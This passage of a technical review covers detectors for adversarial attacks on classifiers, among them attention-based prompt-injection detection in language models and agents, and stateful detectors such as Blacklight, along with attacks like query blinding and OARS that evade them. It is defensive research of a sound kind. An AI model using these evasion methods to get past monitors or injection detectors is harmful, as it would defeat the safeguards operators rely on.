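| Same attack, mixed confidence | 0.840 | 25% | 42% |
| Same attack, low confidence | 0.711 | 12% | 21% |

The second and last rows appear to describe the same attack, so the detection rate fell from 86% to 12% because the training data changed. An operator doesn't know how confident the next attack will make the classifier, so the mixed training set is the more realistic choice. In the mixed test, ML-LOO still caught many more attacks than three rival detectors, which caught 1% to 4% at a 1% false-positive rate. With a different classifier on the 100-class CIFAR-100 dataset, ML-LOO had an AUC of 0.958 for Carlini and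 Wagner's attack but caught only 7% at that false-positive rate. None of the attacks in these experiments tried to evade ML-LOO.

### The cost of an explanation

An exact Shapley calculation needs the model's output for every possible set of visible features. Three features have 8 sets, but the 3,072 colour values of a CIFAR-10 image have 2^3072, so practical methods approximate. Leave-one-out scores need one extra run of the model for each masked value, or 3,072 extra runs for the same image. Integrated gradients need one gradient per step. If a gradient takes about as much compute as three ordinary runs, 50 steps take as much as 150 runs.

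Running the masked copies in parallel would shorten the wait but not reduce the total computation. Computing leave-one-out scores only in the second stage of a cascade would reduce it, but the first stage would have to be very selective. If it forwarded 1% of queries, the explanations would still take about 31 times as much computation as the model itself. To limit the extra computation to 10%, it could forward only about 1 query in 31,000. With 50-step integrated gradients instead, it could forward about 1 query in 1,500 within the same limit.

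Both methods are therefore better suited to offline checks of selected queries than to online checks of all traffic. Fidel and colleagues' signatures should take much less compute because they explain only the last step of the classifier, but for the same reason they may add little information beyond the activations.

### Attention as a cheap substitute in language models

Language models already compute something similar to an attribution. At each step, each of the model's many components called attention heads gives every token so far a weight and draws more information from tokens with larger weights. A head's weights add up to 1. They show where the head gets its information, but not how much that information changes the answer, so they are a rough explanation at best.

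*Attention Tracker* (Hung, Ko and colleagues, 2024) uses attention weights to detect prompt injection. An application might give a model the instruction "Analyse the attitude of the following sentence", followed by a user's sentence. On normal data, the last token of the prompt, from which the model starts its answer, usually attends strongly to the instruction. If the sentence contains an injected command, some heads shift their attention from the instruction to the command. Hung and colleagues call this the distraction effect.

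To find these heads, they generate 30 random sentences and make an attacked copy of each by adding a simple command to ignore the instruction. They record how much attention each head gives to the instruction and keep the head if

μ_N − 4σ_N > μ_A + 4σ_A,

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation for normal (N) and attacked (A) sentences. For example, a head with a mean of 0.60 and a standard deviation of 0.04 on normal sentences, and 0.20 and 0.03 on attacked ones, qualifies because 0.44 is greater than 0.32. The focus score of a new prompt is the average attention that the selected heads give to the instruction. The detector flags the prompt if the score is below a threshold.

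Hung and colleagues tested five open models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters on two collections of prompt injections. They report an AUC up to 10% higher than existing detectors achieve. The method uses attention values that the model already computes, so it adds negligible computation and is fast enough for online use. However, it requires access to the model's internals, which a company that rents a model from another company usually doesn't have.

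Attacks with higher success rates also drew more attention away from the instruction. If this relationship always held, an attacker could avoid detection only by making the attack weaker. But the comparison used attacks from an existing benchmark, and an attacker who knew about the focus score could look for commands that work without drawing the selected heads' attention away from the instruction.

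Even without such an attacker, the method has trouble detecting attacks on AI agents. *Attention-based Classification for Indirect Prompt Injection* (Kawasaki and Lee, 2026) tested it on AgentDojo, a benchmark that hides commands in the data an agent retrieves while doing tasks such as banking. Detection was close to chance for most of the models. The sample had only 51 cases, but luck is unlikely to explain poor results across several models.

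Kawasaki and Lee blame the long, structured text that an agent's tools return. Length could matter because Attention Tracker's public code divides the attention on the instruction by the attention on the instruction and data together. If a head spread its attention evenly over 20 tokens of instruction and 20 of data, the ratio would be 0.5. With 2,000 tokens of data, it would be about 0.01, even if the data were harmless. Real heads don't spread attention evenly, but a threshold set on short prompts may well fail on long ones.

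AttnDA, a proposed replacement, uses a weighted combination of all heads instead of an unweighted average of a few. Each head's weight is roughly the difference between its mean focus scores on attacked and normal prompts, divided by the sum of the two variances. AttnDA improved detection on benchmarks with agents and tools, but only when trained on data from the setting where it would be used. Detectors trained on other data still performed poorly on AgentDojo.

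AttnDA worked better when it ignored correlations between heads, even though accounting for correlations is the main advantage of the Mahalanobis distance. When Kawasaki and Lee estimated all the correlations, performance on new datasets fell to chance. They probably had too little data. A model with 1,024 heads has about 525,000 variances and covariances to estimate, and one of their training sets had only 546 examples.

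### A detector that looked for noses and eyes

*Attacks Meet Interpretability* (Tao, Ma and colleagues, 2018) introduced AmI, a detector for face recognition that is the clearest cautionary example of explanation-based detection. AmI checks whether a classifier identifies a person from features that people can recognise. In the road sign example, this would mean checking that the label depends on the outline and digits instead of the texture.

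AmI first finds the neurons that respond to each facial feature. For the nose, it pastes other people's noses into a photograph and records which neurons change most. It then pastes the original nose into photographs of other people and records which neurons change least. Tao and colleagues call the neurons on both lists "witnesses" for the nose. They repeated the procedure for the eyes and mouth, using ten photographs in all.

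They then built a second copy of the classifier that strengthens the witnesses and weakens other highly active neurons. AmI runs both versions on each photograph and flags it if they identify different people. Tao and colleagues tested seven kinds of attack and reported that AmI detected 94% on average, with 9.9% false positives. In the same tests, feature squeezing detected 55%, with 23.3% false positives.

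*Is AmI (Attacks Meet Interpretability) Robust to Adversarial Examples?* (Carlini, 2019) concludes that AmI is not robust. Carlini's attack did not use the explanation. He chose a wrong identity at random, made an adversarial example that the original classifier assigned to that person with high confidence, and checked whether the second version of the classifier agreed. If it didn't, he tried again. He succeeded for every photograph, after a median of 25 attempts, so AmI detected none of the final images.

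Even if attackers need a median of only 25 attempts to get past AmI, it can still detect most single attempts. If every attempt had the same chance of success, about 2.7% would succeed and AmI would catch the other 97%. In a live service, an attacker would typically trigger about 24 flags before getting through, and an operator who kept track of them could close the account. But an attacker with copies of both versions can make all the attempts on a private machine and send only the image that succeeds. Carlini also expects that an attack designed for AmI would be much more efficient.

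Ma and Ye (2025) re-examined the dispute in *Enhancing Adversarial Example Detection Through Model Explanation* and couldn't reproduce the original results with the published settings. For one attack that puts a patch on the photograph, they detected 19% of attempts instead of the reported 97%. They could match the reported figures by changing β, which controls how much AmI strengthens the witnesses, but different attacks needed different values. An operator can't choose β this way because they don't know which attack is coming.

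Ma and Ye also found three adversarial examples, made with Carlini's published code, that evaded AmI at the default β of 60. With β reduced to 5, AmI caught all three, but it also flagged 4,948 of the 5,385 images (92%) that the original classifier had labelled correctly. These images came from failed attacks, but Ma and Ye count them as benign because they didn't fool the classifier.

The formula for strengthening explains much of this. AmI multiplies the activation v of a witness by

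1.15 + 1 − e^(−(v − min)/(βσ)),

where min and σ are the minimum and standard deviation of the witnesses' activations in that layer. If v is three standard deviations above the minimum, the factor is 1.20 at β = 60 and 1.60 at β = 5. The lower setting distorts the second classifier so much that it disagrees with the original about almost everyone. Ma and Ye also found that the results depended on the operating system and software framework, so an operator would have to calibrate AmI again after changing either.

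### Fooling the model and its explanation together

All these detectors compute the explanation from the same model and input as the decision. If A is the attribution method and g is the function that scores the attributions, the detector's score is

s(x) = g(A(f, x)).

The attacker chooses x and so influences both f(x) and s(x), as with any other stateless detector. With a small photograph, the attacker can adjust 3,072 values and has to meet only two conditions, a wrong label and a score below the threshold τ. This is a good reason to expect that a solution exists, though it doesn't prove it.

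The argument about robust features doesn't rule this out. The attacker can't add digits to a stop sign without anyone noticing, but a real classifier has no reliable input indicating whether digits are present. It infers their presence from pixels, using neurons that a small change may activate like any others. Suppose the attacker's change makes the classifier behave as if the stop sign had a round outline and digits as well as the texture. Then f = 0.9 and all three Shapley values are 0.3, as for a genuine speed limit sign. The explanation correctly describes what the classifier computed, but the classifier is wrong about what is on the sign.

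*Interpretable Deep Learning under Fire* (2020) studies attacks on a prediction and its explanation together. Similarly, Yang and colleagues note that an attacker with white-box access can fool both the classifier and an earlier detector that uses a neural network trained on maps of pixel attributions. This criticism also applies to ML-LOO, since its logistic regression is also a learned function of the image.

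An attacker may also be able to manipulate the explanation method itself, which is the subject of *Fooling LIME and SHAP* by Slack and colleagues. Methods that mask features create strange inputs, such as a photograph with missing pixels, and a model's output on those may be a poor guide to how it handles ordinary photographs. Some attacks on explanations need more access than a customer has. *Backdooring Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), for example, covers backdoors that someone has to plant in the model, so they matter mainly to an operator who deploys a model from an untrusted source.

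### Would several explanations be harder to fool?

Computing several kinds of explanation, as is commonly suggested, means an attacker has to make all of them look normal, but they don't provide independent evidence because they all depend on the same image. An attacker can search for an image that fools the model and keeps the combined score below the threshold. ML-LOO does something similar to this suggestion by explaining neurons in several layers, and its results on mixed-confidence attacks suggest that the extra explanations help against attackers who ignore the detector.

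Raising an alarm whenever two methods disagree would also be unreliable. On the genuine speed limit sign, leave-one-out gives 0.3, 0 and 0, while the Shapley values are 0.3, 0.3 and 0.3. On the attacked stop sign, the two methods agree exactly, so in this example the rule would flag the honest customer and miss the attacker. A detector would have to learn how much disagreement is normal, and a convincing test of it would need an attacker who targets all the explanations at once.

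Making the model itself more robust may be more promising, because it gives the attacker less influence over both the decision and its explanation. Yang and colleagues cite evidence that attributions are less sensitive to small changes when the model has been trained on adversarial examples. But most of the benefit might come from the robust model rather than the detector, so an operator should check whether the detector still catches enough of the remaining attacks to be worth running.

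### Explaining an alarm to an analyst

Explanations can also help analysts interpret alarms from other detectors. In this case the operator should explain the detector's score, since the analyst wants to know why it flagged the query. For example, if a harmful-request classifier flags a long document, attributions could highlight the two sentences that raised the score most, and the analyst might see at once that they are quoted from a news story.

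The extra computation is much easier to justify here, because only flagged queries need an explanation. In the service with 10 million queries a day and 10,099 alarms, an explanation that took 150 runs of the detector would add about 15% to the daily computation if the detector were as large as the deployed model, and far less if it were small. If explanations reduced the review time from three minutes to two per alarm, they would save about 170 hours of work a day.

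Even if attention weights make a poor detector, displaying them could help an analyst find one suspicious line in a long e-mail. In Hung and colleagues' examples, attention moved to the injected command. But the attacker can influence the display, and an analyst who reads only the highlighted text could miss a harmful request elsewhere. The display should therefore make it easy to read the rest of the e-mail.

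The operator should be careful about showing these explanations to customers. They could help an attacker learn what the detector reacts to, and explanations of the main model's answers can help someone copy that model. *SoK* (2026), a study of privacy attacks that use explanations, cites two model extraction methods that use them.

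## Comparing each query with earlier ones

An attacker who searches for an adversarial example on a remote service sends many similar queries. A stateful detector can detect this similarity and raise an alarm before the attacker finds an input that works.

The detector measures the distance between a new query's features and those in its query store, and flags the query if the distance is at most a threshold τ. Because a small distance is suspicious, the score s from the earlier formula is the negative of this distance. The table shows how two designs implement the parts of a stateful detector: Stateful Detection (Chen and colleagues) and the system in *Blacklight* (Li, Shan and colleagues, 2022).

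| Part | Stateful Detection | Blacklight |
|---|---|---|
| Feature extractor | A neural network that outputs 256 numbers | 50 hashes of short runs of pixel values |
| Query store | One per account, emptied after each alarm | One for all accounts, emptied every day or two |
| Similarity measure | Mean distance to the 50 nearest stored queries | Hashes shared with the most similar stored query |
| Threshold | Set for 0.1% false positives | More than 25 of the 50 hashes |
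| Action | Close the account | Refuse the query |

### Distance to fifty neighbours

Stateful Detection could have compared images pixel by pixel, but a slight shift or rotation changes most pixel values while the picture looks the same. The operator would also have to store every customer's images in full. Chen and colleagues instead trained a small neural network, the encoder E, to give similar pictures similar descriptions. The training minimises

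‖E(a) − E(a′)‖² + max(0, m² − ‖E(b) − E(c)‖²),

where a′ is an altered copy of image a, and b and c are two different images. The first term pulls copies together. The second pushes different images apart until the distance between their descriptions reaches the margin m.

For each new query, the detector finds the 50 nearest queries in the same account's store and averages their distances. Using more neighbours let the researchers set a looser threshold at the same false-positive rate, but the gain levelled off at about 50. Using more neighbours also delays the first alarm, because the detector can't compute the average until the store contains that many queries.

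Chen and colleagues set τ so that the detector would flag 0.1% of the CIFAR-10 training images if one account sent them all in random order. These images are separate small photographs rather than bursts of shots of the same scene, so a real service would probably see more false alarms at the same threshold.

### Why the alarms stop at one in 51

The researchers tested two attacks on a service that returns only labels. NES estimates gradients from random samples, while the Boundary Attack follows the boundary between labels. Neither attack was designed to evade the detector, and both eventually found an adversarial example every time. NES needed 325,200 queries on average and set off 6,377 alarms, while the Boundary Attack needed 14,720 queries and set off 288.

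NES looks far easier to detect, but the difference comes entirely from the length of the attacks. The detector empties the account's store after each alarm, since the operator is supposed to have closed the account. The attacker then needs 50 queries on a new account to fill the store again, so the 51st is the first that can raise an alarm. Zheng, Feng and colleagues (2022), in *Stateful Detection of Adversarial Reprogramming*, give the general limit for Q queries and k neighbours:

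alarms ≤ Q / (k + 1), rounded down.

The most alarms the attacks could set off is about 6,376 for NES (325,200 / 51) and about 289 for the Boundary Attack (14,720 / 51). Both reached that maximum, apart from rounding in the averages. The detector therefore recognised them at practically every opportunity, but its detection rate by query can't exceed 1/51, or about 2%, however obvious the attack is.

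### Asking about an image without sending it

An attacker who knows about the detector can try to learn an image's label without sending that image. Chen and colleagues call this query blinding. The attacker sends an altered version that the detector shouldn't connect with earlier queries, then infers the original's label from the answer. The simplest alterations, such as rotating the image or changing its brightness, usually leave the label the same. A stronger method trains a neural network called an auto-encoder to produce versions that differ as much as possible from one another but keep the label.

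| Attack | Attacks that succeed | Queries | Alarms | Most alarms possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NES, unmodified | 100% | 325,200 | 6,377 | 6,376 |
| NES with brightness changes | 55% | 13,500 | 264 | 264 |
| NES with larger brightness changes | 43% | 24,500 | 481 | 480 |
| NES with the auto-encoder | 76% | 13,400 | 97 | 262 |
| Boundary Attack, unmodified | 100% | 14,720 | 288 | 288 |
| Boundary Attack with the auto-encoder | 61% | 34,200 | 240 | 670 |

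The last column is the number of queries divided by 51. Simple alterations didn't hide the attack, since the alarms stayed at the limit. This was largely due to the encoder. When the researchers replaced it with plain pixel distance, the larger brightness changes set off 60 alarms instead of 481. However, they had trained the encoder on the same kinds of alteration they tested. They hadn't trained it on the auto-encoder's versions, and for those the alarms fell to a little over a third of the limit.

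Chen and colleagues conclude that their defence remains secure against query blinding. That conclusion is too favourable, because the best attack reduced the number of accounts needed from 6,377 to 97. Most of this reduction came from the blinded NES attacks using far fewer samples for each estimate, which cut the number of queries by a factor of 24. Disguising the queries cut the alarms per query by a factor of 2.7. However, the account figures are averages over successful attempts only, so they exclude the accounts that an attacker uses up in failed attempts.

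Whether needing 97 accounts is a serious obstacle depends on what an account costs. Chen and colleagues also calculate how much time or money an attack would take for someone who has only one account and somehow knows which queries will raise an alarm. If the store keeps each query for 100 hours, this attacker has to wait for it to empty 97 times, which takes over a year. If it keeps the last 10,000 queries instead, the attacker can flush it with unrelated images. At one commercial service's prices at the time, this would raise the cost of one adversarial example from about $20 to about $1,500.

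These results apply only to services that return labels without probabilities. If the service also returns probabilities, the attacker can query points some distance from the image and extrapolate, because a classifier's outputs change almost linearly over short distances. Chen and colleagues confirmed that a version of NES can evade their detector this way. An operator who relies on the detector therefore has a reason to withhold probabilities from customers.

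The method also can't protect against an attacker who will accept any mistake. The test classifier was 92% accurate, so someone who sent ordinary, unrelated photographs would find a misclassified one after about 13 attempts.

### One store per account or one for everybody

Li and colleagues illustrate the weakness of separate stores with an attack of 328 queries. Each time Stateful Detection caught the attacker, the attacker continued from a new account. The detector rejected 6 queries, and the service answered the other 322, which was enough for the attack to succeed.

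A more careful attacker could send 30 queries from each account and never trigger an alarm. This takes more accounts than using each one until it is caught, but the operator never learns that an attack took place. Against such an attacker, the detector acts as a quota of 50 similar queries per account, and its value depends on how hard it is to open accounts in bulk.

If a detector keeps every account's queries in a single store, an attacker gains nothing by switching accounts. But comparing each query with everyone's traffic is slow. Li and colleagues put a million queries into one store and found that Stateful Detection took 12 seconds to check each new query, and PRADA, a detector designed to detect model extraction, took 3.4 seconds. The classifier itself took 50 milliseconds.

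A shared store also lets customers affect one another. If two people upload the same news photograph, the second may get a refusal. An attacker could upload pictures that other customers are likely to send, so that those customers get refusals, or upload a picture to find out whether someone else has recently sent it. Separate stores avoid these problems, so they may be better where each account belongs to a verified business and strangers can't easily open one.

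### Blacklight on a small photograph

Blacklight makes a shared store practical by replacing the distance calculation with a search for exact matches. It processes the 3,072 colour values of a CIFAR-10 image, each from 0 to 255, as follows:

1. It rounds the values into bins 50 wide. For example, 120 and 123 both fall in the bin from 100 to 149, so a change from one to the other disappears.
2. It writes the rounded values in one long row and takes every run of 20 consecutive values. There are 3,072 − 20 + 1 = 3,053 of these overlapping windows.
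3. It computes a hash of each window, a number that looks random but is always the same for the same window. Changing even one rounded value gives the window a completely different hash.
4. It keeps the 50 largest hashes as the image's fingerprint.
5. It flags the image if more than 25 of these hashes also appear in the fingerprint of any one earlier query.

Keeping only the largest hashes amounts to taking a random sample of an image's windows. If two images share most of their windows, they also share most of their hashes, so their largest 50 will be mostly the same. Random samples drawn separately for each image would have few windows in common. An attacker can't predict which windows will end up in the fingerprint, because the hash includes a secret random value called a salt.

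The published version also adds a secret random number to each colour value before rounding, which moves the edges of the bins. Without it, an attacker can work out where the edges are and make small changes that cross them. In tests, such attacks succeeded in up to 25% of attempts without the secret numbers and in none with them.

To search the store quickly, Blacklight keeps an index that lists, for each hash, the earlier queries that contain it. It looks up the new query's 50 hashes and finds the earlier query that shares the most of them. With a million stored queries, computing and looking up a small image's fingerprint took 4 to 8 milliseconds on an ordinary desktop processor.

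With its default of 50 hashes of at most 32 bytes each, Blacklight stores up to 1.6 KB per query, or about 16 GB a day for a service with 10 million daily queries. Stateful Detection needs only 512 bytes per query if it stores each of its 256 numbers in two bytes, so Blacklight's advantage is speed rather than storage. The early version of the Blacklight paper, by Li, Shan and colleagues (2020), misprints the fingerprint size as 160 bytes. The published version gives 1.6 KB, which fits the paper's estimate of 2 GB for a million queries.

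### How likely two fingerprints are to match

Suppose two images each have N windows and differ in D of them. A hash can appear in both fingerprints only if it comes from one of the N − D shared windows. The most favourable case for the detector is that both fingerprints pick the same shared windows. The number of matches is then the number of shared windows in a random draw of 50, which gives an upper bound on the probability of a flag:

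Pr(flag) ≤ Σ_k C(N − D, k) · C(D, 50 − k) / C(N, 50), for k = 26 to 50.

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n, and any term that would require more windows than exist is zero. The bound was close to the flag rates that Li and colleagues measured on CIFAR-10.

The formula shows how small a change Blacklight can tolerate. Suppose an attacker moves every colour value by one level out of 255. With bins 50 wide and secret edges, each value has about a 1 in 50 chance of changing bin. A window stays the same only if all 20 of its values do, which has a probability of 0.98^20 ≈ 67%. The same calculation for larger changes gives:

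| Change in every colour value | Windows that stay the same | Upper bound on the probability of a flag |
|---|---|---|
| 1 level | 67% | 99% |
| 2 levels | 44% | 16% |
| 3 levels | 29% | 0.05% |

The detector is less vulnerable than the table implies, even though people can't see a change of three levels. The table describes a single pair of images, while an attacker has to avoid matches among thousands. Many of the attacker's queries also differ by much less than one level per value, because a gradient estimate is accurate only over short distances.

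The steep fall helps protect honest customers from false alarms. Two unrelated photographs share few windows, and if they share 10%, the bound on the chance of a match is less than 1 in 10 trillion. Even with a million stored fingerprints, the chance of an accidental match is then less than 1 in 10 million. False alarms therefore come almost entirely from pictures that really are alike.

### Refusing almost every attack query

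In the 2020 tests, Li and colleagues ran five attacks against classifiers of digits, traffic signs, small photographs and larger photographs. Blacklight flagged at least one query in every attack. When it refused every flagged query and the attacker kept trying, no attack succeeded within 100,000 queries. The table compares Blacklight with Stateful Detection on CIFAR-10. HopSkipJump is a faster version of the Boundary Attack that also estimates gradients, and ECO searches over blocks of pixels without estimating gradients.

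| Attack | Queries flagged by Blacklight | Queries before first flag | Queries flagged by Stateful Detection | Queries before first flag | Attacks that succeed despite Stateful Detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NES, using probabilities | 98.4% | 2 | 1.8% | 52 | 97% |
| NES, using labels | 98.4% | 2 | 1.3% | 52 | 85% |
| Boundary Attack | 68.8% | 28 | 1.0% | 54 | 82% |
| ECO | 99.6% | 2 | 1.8% | 53 | 78% |
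| HopSkipJump | 96.4% | 6 | 1.7% | 52 | 100% |

Stateful Detection flags under 2% of queries because it can flag at most one in 51. The comparison is still fair for an attacker with many accounts, who gets answers to the other 98%, but it would be misleading for a service that requires an identity check for each new account.

Blacklight flags fewer of the Boundary Attack's queries because that attack shrinks its changes slowly, so its queries take longer to become alike. But refusing about two thirds of them was enough to stop the attack. The published version covers eight attacks and ten times as many runs, and its results were similar. Blacklight flagged 64.4% to 99.4% of queries on CIFAR-10.

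The zero success rate is weaker evidence that Blacklight works for some of the other image types. On digits, one version of NES succeeded within the query limit in only 1% of attempts even with no detector. On CIFAR-10, however, the eight attacks succeeded in 89% to 100% of attempts without Blacklight, so the zero rate there is clearly due to the detector.

Because the store is emptied regularly, an attacker can also stop at each refusal and continue after the next reset. With a reset every 24 hours, the fastest attack on CIFAR-10 would need 1,092 days, which is too slow for most attackers who want one particular image soon. The delay is less of an obstacle to someone who automates the process for a thousand images at once, because the waiting times overlap.

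### Innocent near-duplicates

Honest customers also send similar pictures. Blacklight is more likely to flag them than the older Stateful Detection, because it needs only one close match, while Stateful Detection averages over 50 neighbours. Someone who uploads a photograph, brightens it very slightly and uploads it again might well be refused by Blacklight but not by Stateful Detection.

Li and colleagues tested Blacklight on several collections of harmless images:

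| Images | False-positive rate by query |
|---|---|
| A million images from ImageNet | 0.37% |
| Flickr photographs, 80,000 for each of 20 search words | 0.37% on average, from 0.03% ("fly") to 1.01% ("snail") |
| About 550,000 frames from videos of celebrities | 1.74% |

These rates are well above the 0.1% or less that Blacklight achieved on standard test images. If a service receives 10 million image queries a day and 10,000 of them belong to attacks, a false-positive rate of 0.37% produces about 37,000 false alarms. Blacklight would flag about 9,800 of the attack queries, so only about one alarm in five would be real. That share is far too low to justify closing accounts, which is partly why Li and colleagues chose to refuse queries instead.

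They also removed images that were identical in every pixel before testing, including about 33,000 video frames and an average of 1,036 photographs per Flickr search word. A real service can't do this, but it can store each answer and return it when the same image is submitted again, so an attacker learns nothing from repeating a query.

Near-copies are harder to handle. A camera fixed on an empty corridor would probably produce a far higher false-positive rate than the celebrity videos, in which people move and the scene changes. An operator could exempt such a customer, but then an attacker who gained access to the account could search freely. It might be better to give that account a separate store of past queries and a higher threshold, calibrated on its own footage.

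A feature extractor that recognises more kinds of alteration also mistakes more harmless pictures for copies of one another. Li and colleagues tried dhash, a standard method for finding edited copies of an image, in place of their fingerprints. It flagged over 10% of the Flickr photographs and 67% of the video frames.

### Text and borrowed models

The same approach works for text classifiers, where an attacker might replace one word at a time until a classifier mistakes a negative film review for a positive one. Li and colleagues converted each word into a list of numbers, then rounded and hashed the numbers as they did for pixels. Blacklight flagged at least 99.7% of the queries in three attacks, usually starting with the second query. It also flagged 0.49% of harmless reviews. *Proactive Detection of Query-based Adversarial Scenarios in NLP Systems* reports a detection rate of over 99.9%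 for another history-based text detector.

Film reviews are an easy case for this kind of detector because few people write nearly the same one. But a company's app may add the same long instructions to every customer's question, so thousands of legitimate queries to a language model can be almost identical. A detector for such a service would have to ignore the shared text, and an attacker might be able to hide changes there.

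Zheng and colleagues applied Stateful Detection to adversarial reprogramming, in which an attacker uses someone else's model for a different task. In their tests, the attacker puts a medical image inside a frame designed to make a classifier for everyday objects in effect sort skin lesions or eye scans. The attacker designs the frame by sending a long series of similar queries. Stateful Detection can raise at most one alarm per 51 queries, and it raised between 83% and 97% of that maximum.

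When the attacker first designed the frame on another model and only refined it on the target, this share fell to between 68% and 89%. The attacker gained more from the shorter search, which in one case reduced the number of alarms from 1,810 to 208. Zheng and colleagues didn't test an attacker who tried to evade the detector, so these figures show only that ordinary reprogramming leaves the expected pattern.

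### Detection against false alarms

Lowering Blacklight's detection threshold can catch more attacks, but it also causes more false positives. In CIFAR-10 tests that allowed attackers to make changes four times as large as usual, Blacklight detected 40% of Boundary Attacks with a threshold of 25 shared hashes. Lowering the threshold to 15 raised this to 95%, but it also raised the false-positive rate from almost zero to 0.74%. Detection of HopSkipJump was 40% at both thresholds. There were only 20 runs of each attack, so the detection rates are rough.

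Hooda, Mangaokar and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks*, look for a general limit. Suppose an attacker adds random noise δ to an image to estimate a gradient, and the feature extractor stretches distances between images by a factor of at least K_L and at most K_U. The argument has three steps:

1. The detector flags the noisy image only if its features are within τ of the original's. This requires the length of the noise, ‖δ‖, to be at most τ/K_L.
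2. Two harmless images whose distance is at most τ/K_U always cause a false alarm. If M is the average distance between harmless images, a false-positive rate of F therefore requires τ ≤ K_U · M / (1 − F).
3. Combining the two gives a limit on the detection rate by query, D:

D ≤ Pr(‖δ‖ ≤ (K_U / K_L) · M / (1 − F)).

A lower false-positive rate or larger noise reduces the limit. But the formula helps little in choosing a threshold. At the false-positive rates an operator would accept, 1 − F is almost 1, so reducing F from 0.1% to 0.01% hardly changes the limit. The second step is also loose, because it uses only the average distance between harmless images, while false alarms come from the few pairs that are unusually close.

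In experiments, Hooda and colleagues compared Blacklight with PIHA, a detector from Choi, Shin and Choi (2023). PIHA slightly blurs the image, discards everything except hue, and adds up the values in blocks of 7 × 7 pixels. It then records whether each block's total is higher or lower than its neighbours'. Small changes to individual pixels mostly cancel out within a block, and a change in brightness should have little effect on hue.

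At the same false-positive rate, PIHA flagged more of the noisy images than Blacklight did. Hooda and colleagues connect this with PIHA's higher ratio of K_U to K_L, which raises the limit in the formula. This explanation is doubtful because a higher limit allows better detection without guaranteeing it, and an extractor that distorted distances at random would also have a high ratio. The theorem also requires features that change smoothly with the image, which neither detector has.

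PIHA's advantage might also shrink on real traffic, because the harmless images in these tests were random samples from large collections. PIHA ignores fine detail, as dhash does, so it could have similar trouble with video frames. It is also slow, so the researchers measured its false alarms on 100,000 large images instead of a million and extrapolated.

With larger noise, both detectors raised more false alarms when set to catch the same share of attack queries. On larger photographs, both did poorly once the noise had a standard deviation above 0.01. However, Hooda and colleagues found that larger noise also made the attacker's gradient estimates less accurate, so each step did less to fool the classifier. *Mind the Gap* (2025), a later proposal, focuses on how an attacker updates one query to make the next.

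The attacker must therefore add enough noise to avoid a match, but not so much that the answer is no longer useful. Li and colleagues' own adaptive attacks failed to find this balance, because those that avoided matches had to change the images so much that the answers no longer helped the attack. Feng and colleagues did find a balance against both Blacklight and PIHA, using an attack that adjusts its queries after each refusal, since a refusal reveals that the query was too close to an earlier one.

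## Responding to an alarm without revealing the rule

Blacklight refuses a query that is too similar to an earlier one, so the attacker learns from each refusal or answer which side of the threshold τ the query fell on. Any other visible verdict would reveal the same thing.

Suppose a detector refuses every image whose distance from an earlier one is at most τ, and an attacker knows only that τ is between 0 and 1. If the service answers a query at a distance of 0.5, τ must be below 0.5. If it refuses, τ is at least 0.5. Each well-chosen query halves the remaining range, so ten verdicts can narrow it to about a thousandth of its original size. In practice, the attacker can't compute the detector's distance, but can vary how much the images differ and watch how often the service refuses them. Secret random numbers in the detector make single verdicts near the threshold less reliable, so the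 attacker needs more verdicts, but the refusal rate still rises as the images become more alike.

### What each response costs

An operator has to weigh how much a response harms an honest customer after a false alarm against how much it teaches an attacker.

| Response | Harm of a false alarm | What the attacker learns |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse the query | The customer goes without one answer | The verdict on that query, at once |
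| Ban the account at once | The customer loses the service | That the latest query probably raised the alarm |
| Ban the account after a random number of further queries | The customer loses the service slightly later | That one of the recent queries raised the alarm |
| Return an altered answer | The customer may rely on a wrong answer | Nothing at first, though repeated queries can expose the change |
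| Slow the account down | The customer waits, which could break a live application | That the account is under suspicion, if the delay is noticeable |
| Ask for proof of identity | The customer loses time and privacy, and some can't comply | That the account is under suspicion |
| Send the query to a human reviewer | A stranger reads the customer's data | Nothing until the operator acts |

If Blacklight raised about 37,000 false alarms a day, as in the earlier example, most customers would tolerate having those queries refused. Closing up to 37,000 accounts a day would ruin the business, and spending three minutes reviewing each alarm would take 1,850 hours a day.

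Chen and colleagues suggest the random delay before a ban so that the attacker doesn't know exactly when the detector flagged the attack. The delay also gives the attacker more answers. If the operator allows up to 99 more queries after the first alarm, or about 50 on average, each account yields about twice as many, and the Boundary Attack would need roughly 150 accounts instead of 288. An attacker with cheap accounts can still learn the rule by sending a different kind of query from each account and seeing which accounts get banned.

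Altered answers hide the alarm better than refusals, but they can do more harm. Feng and colleagues consider replacing refusals with random labels or noisy probabilities, and point out that an attacker could study the distribution of the answers to identify the random ones. A random label may also be what the attacker wants. If someone submits the same photograph of a dog twice and the service labels the second copy a cat, it has misclassified an unaltered image. An honest customer who resubmits a medical scan could also get a false label, and might act on it.

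Small random changes to the probabilities are less dangerous, but an attacker can average them out. Suppose the attacker needs to detect a drop from 0.93 to 0.91, and the service adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.05. The attacker learns little from one answer, but the average of 100 answers has a standard deviation of only 0.005. Reusing stored answers for identical images blocks only the simplest version of this attack.

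*Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion* (2026) proposes distorting the model's output probabilities in a fixed way that misdirects the attacker's search. Averaging can't remove the distortion, because it is the same every time. In the paper's own tests, the defence held up against an attack that averages answers and another that tries to learn the defence's pattern. If an operator distorts everybody's probabilities, there is no alarm for an attacker to notice. However, some customers use the probabilities to decide which cases need a human expert, so the operator would have to check that they can still do so.

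Slowing an account down works only against long attacks. At one query a minute, an attack of 1,540 queries takes about 26 hours, but one of 145 queries takes less than two and a half hours, and both lengths are realistic. An attacker can also use several accounts in parallel. Identity checks make extra accounts harder to get, which matters most when a detector keeps a separate store for each account.

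### How refusals defeated four detectors

Feng and colleagues call their attack Oracle-guided Adaptive Rejection Sampling (OARS). An oracle is anything that answers an attacker's yes-or-no questions, and here it is the detector itself. OARS adds two steps to existing attacks. It uses the first refusals to learn how different the queries must be, then replaces any query the service still refuses with a new random one.

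The OARS paper added OARS to six attacks and tested them on Blacklight, PIHA, Chen and colleagues' Stateful Detection and a detector for malware in industrial devices. Each attack could use up to 100,000 queries per image. The table shows the results against Blacklight, averaged over 100 images per test, except that the query counts are averaged over successful attacks only. QEBA is a variant of HopSkipJump, Square changes blocks of pixels at random, and SurFree searches in random directions without estimating a gradient.

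| Attack with OARS | Success on CIFAR-10 | Queries | Success on ImageNet | Queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NES, using probabilities | 99% | 1,540 | 100% | 10,551 |
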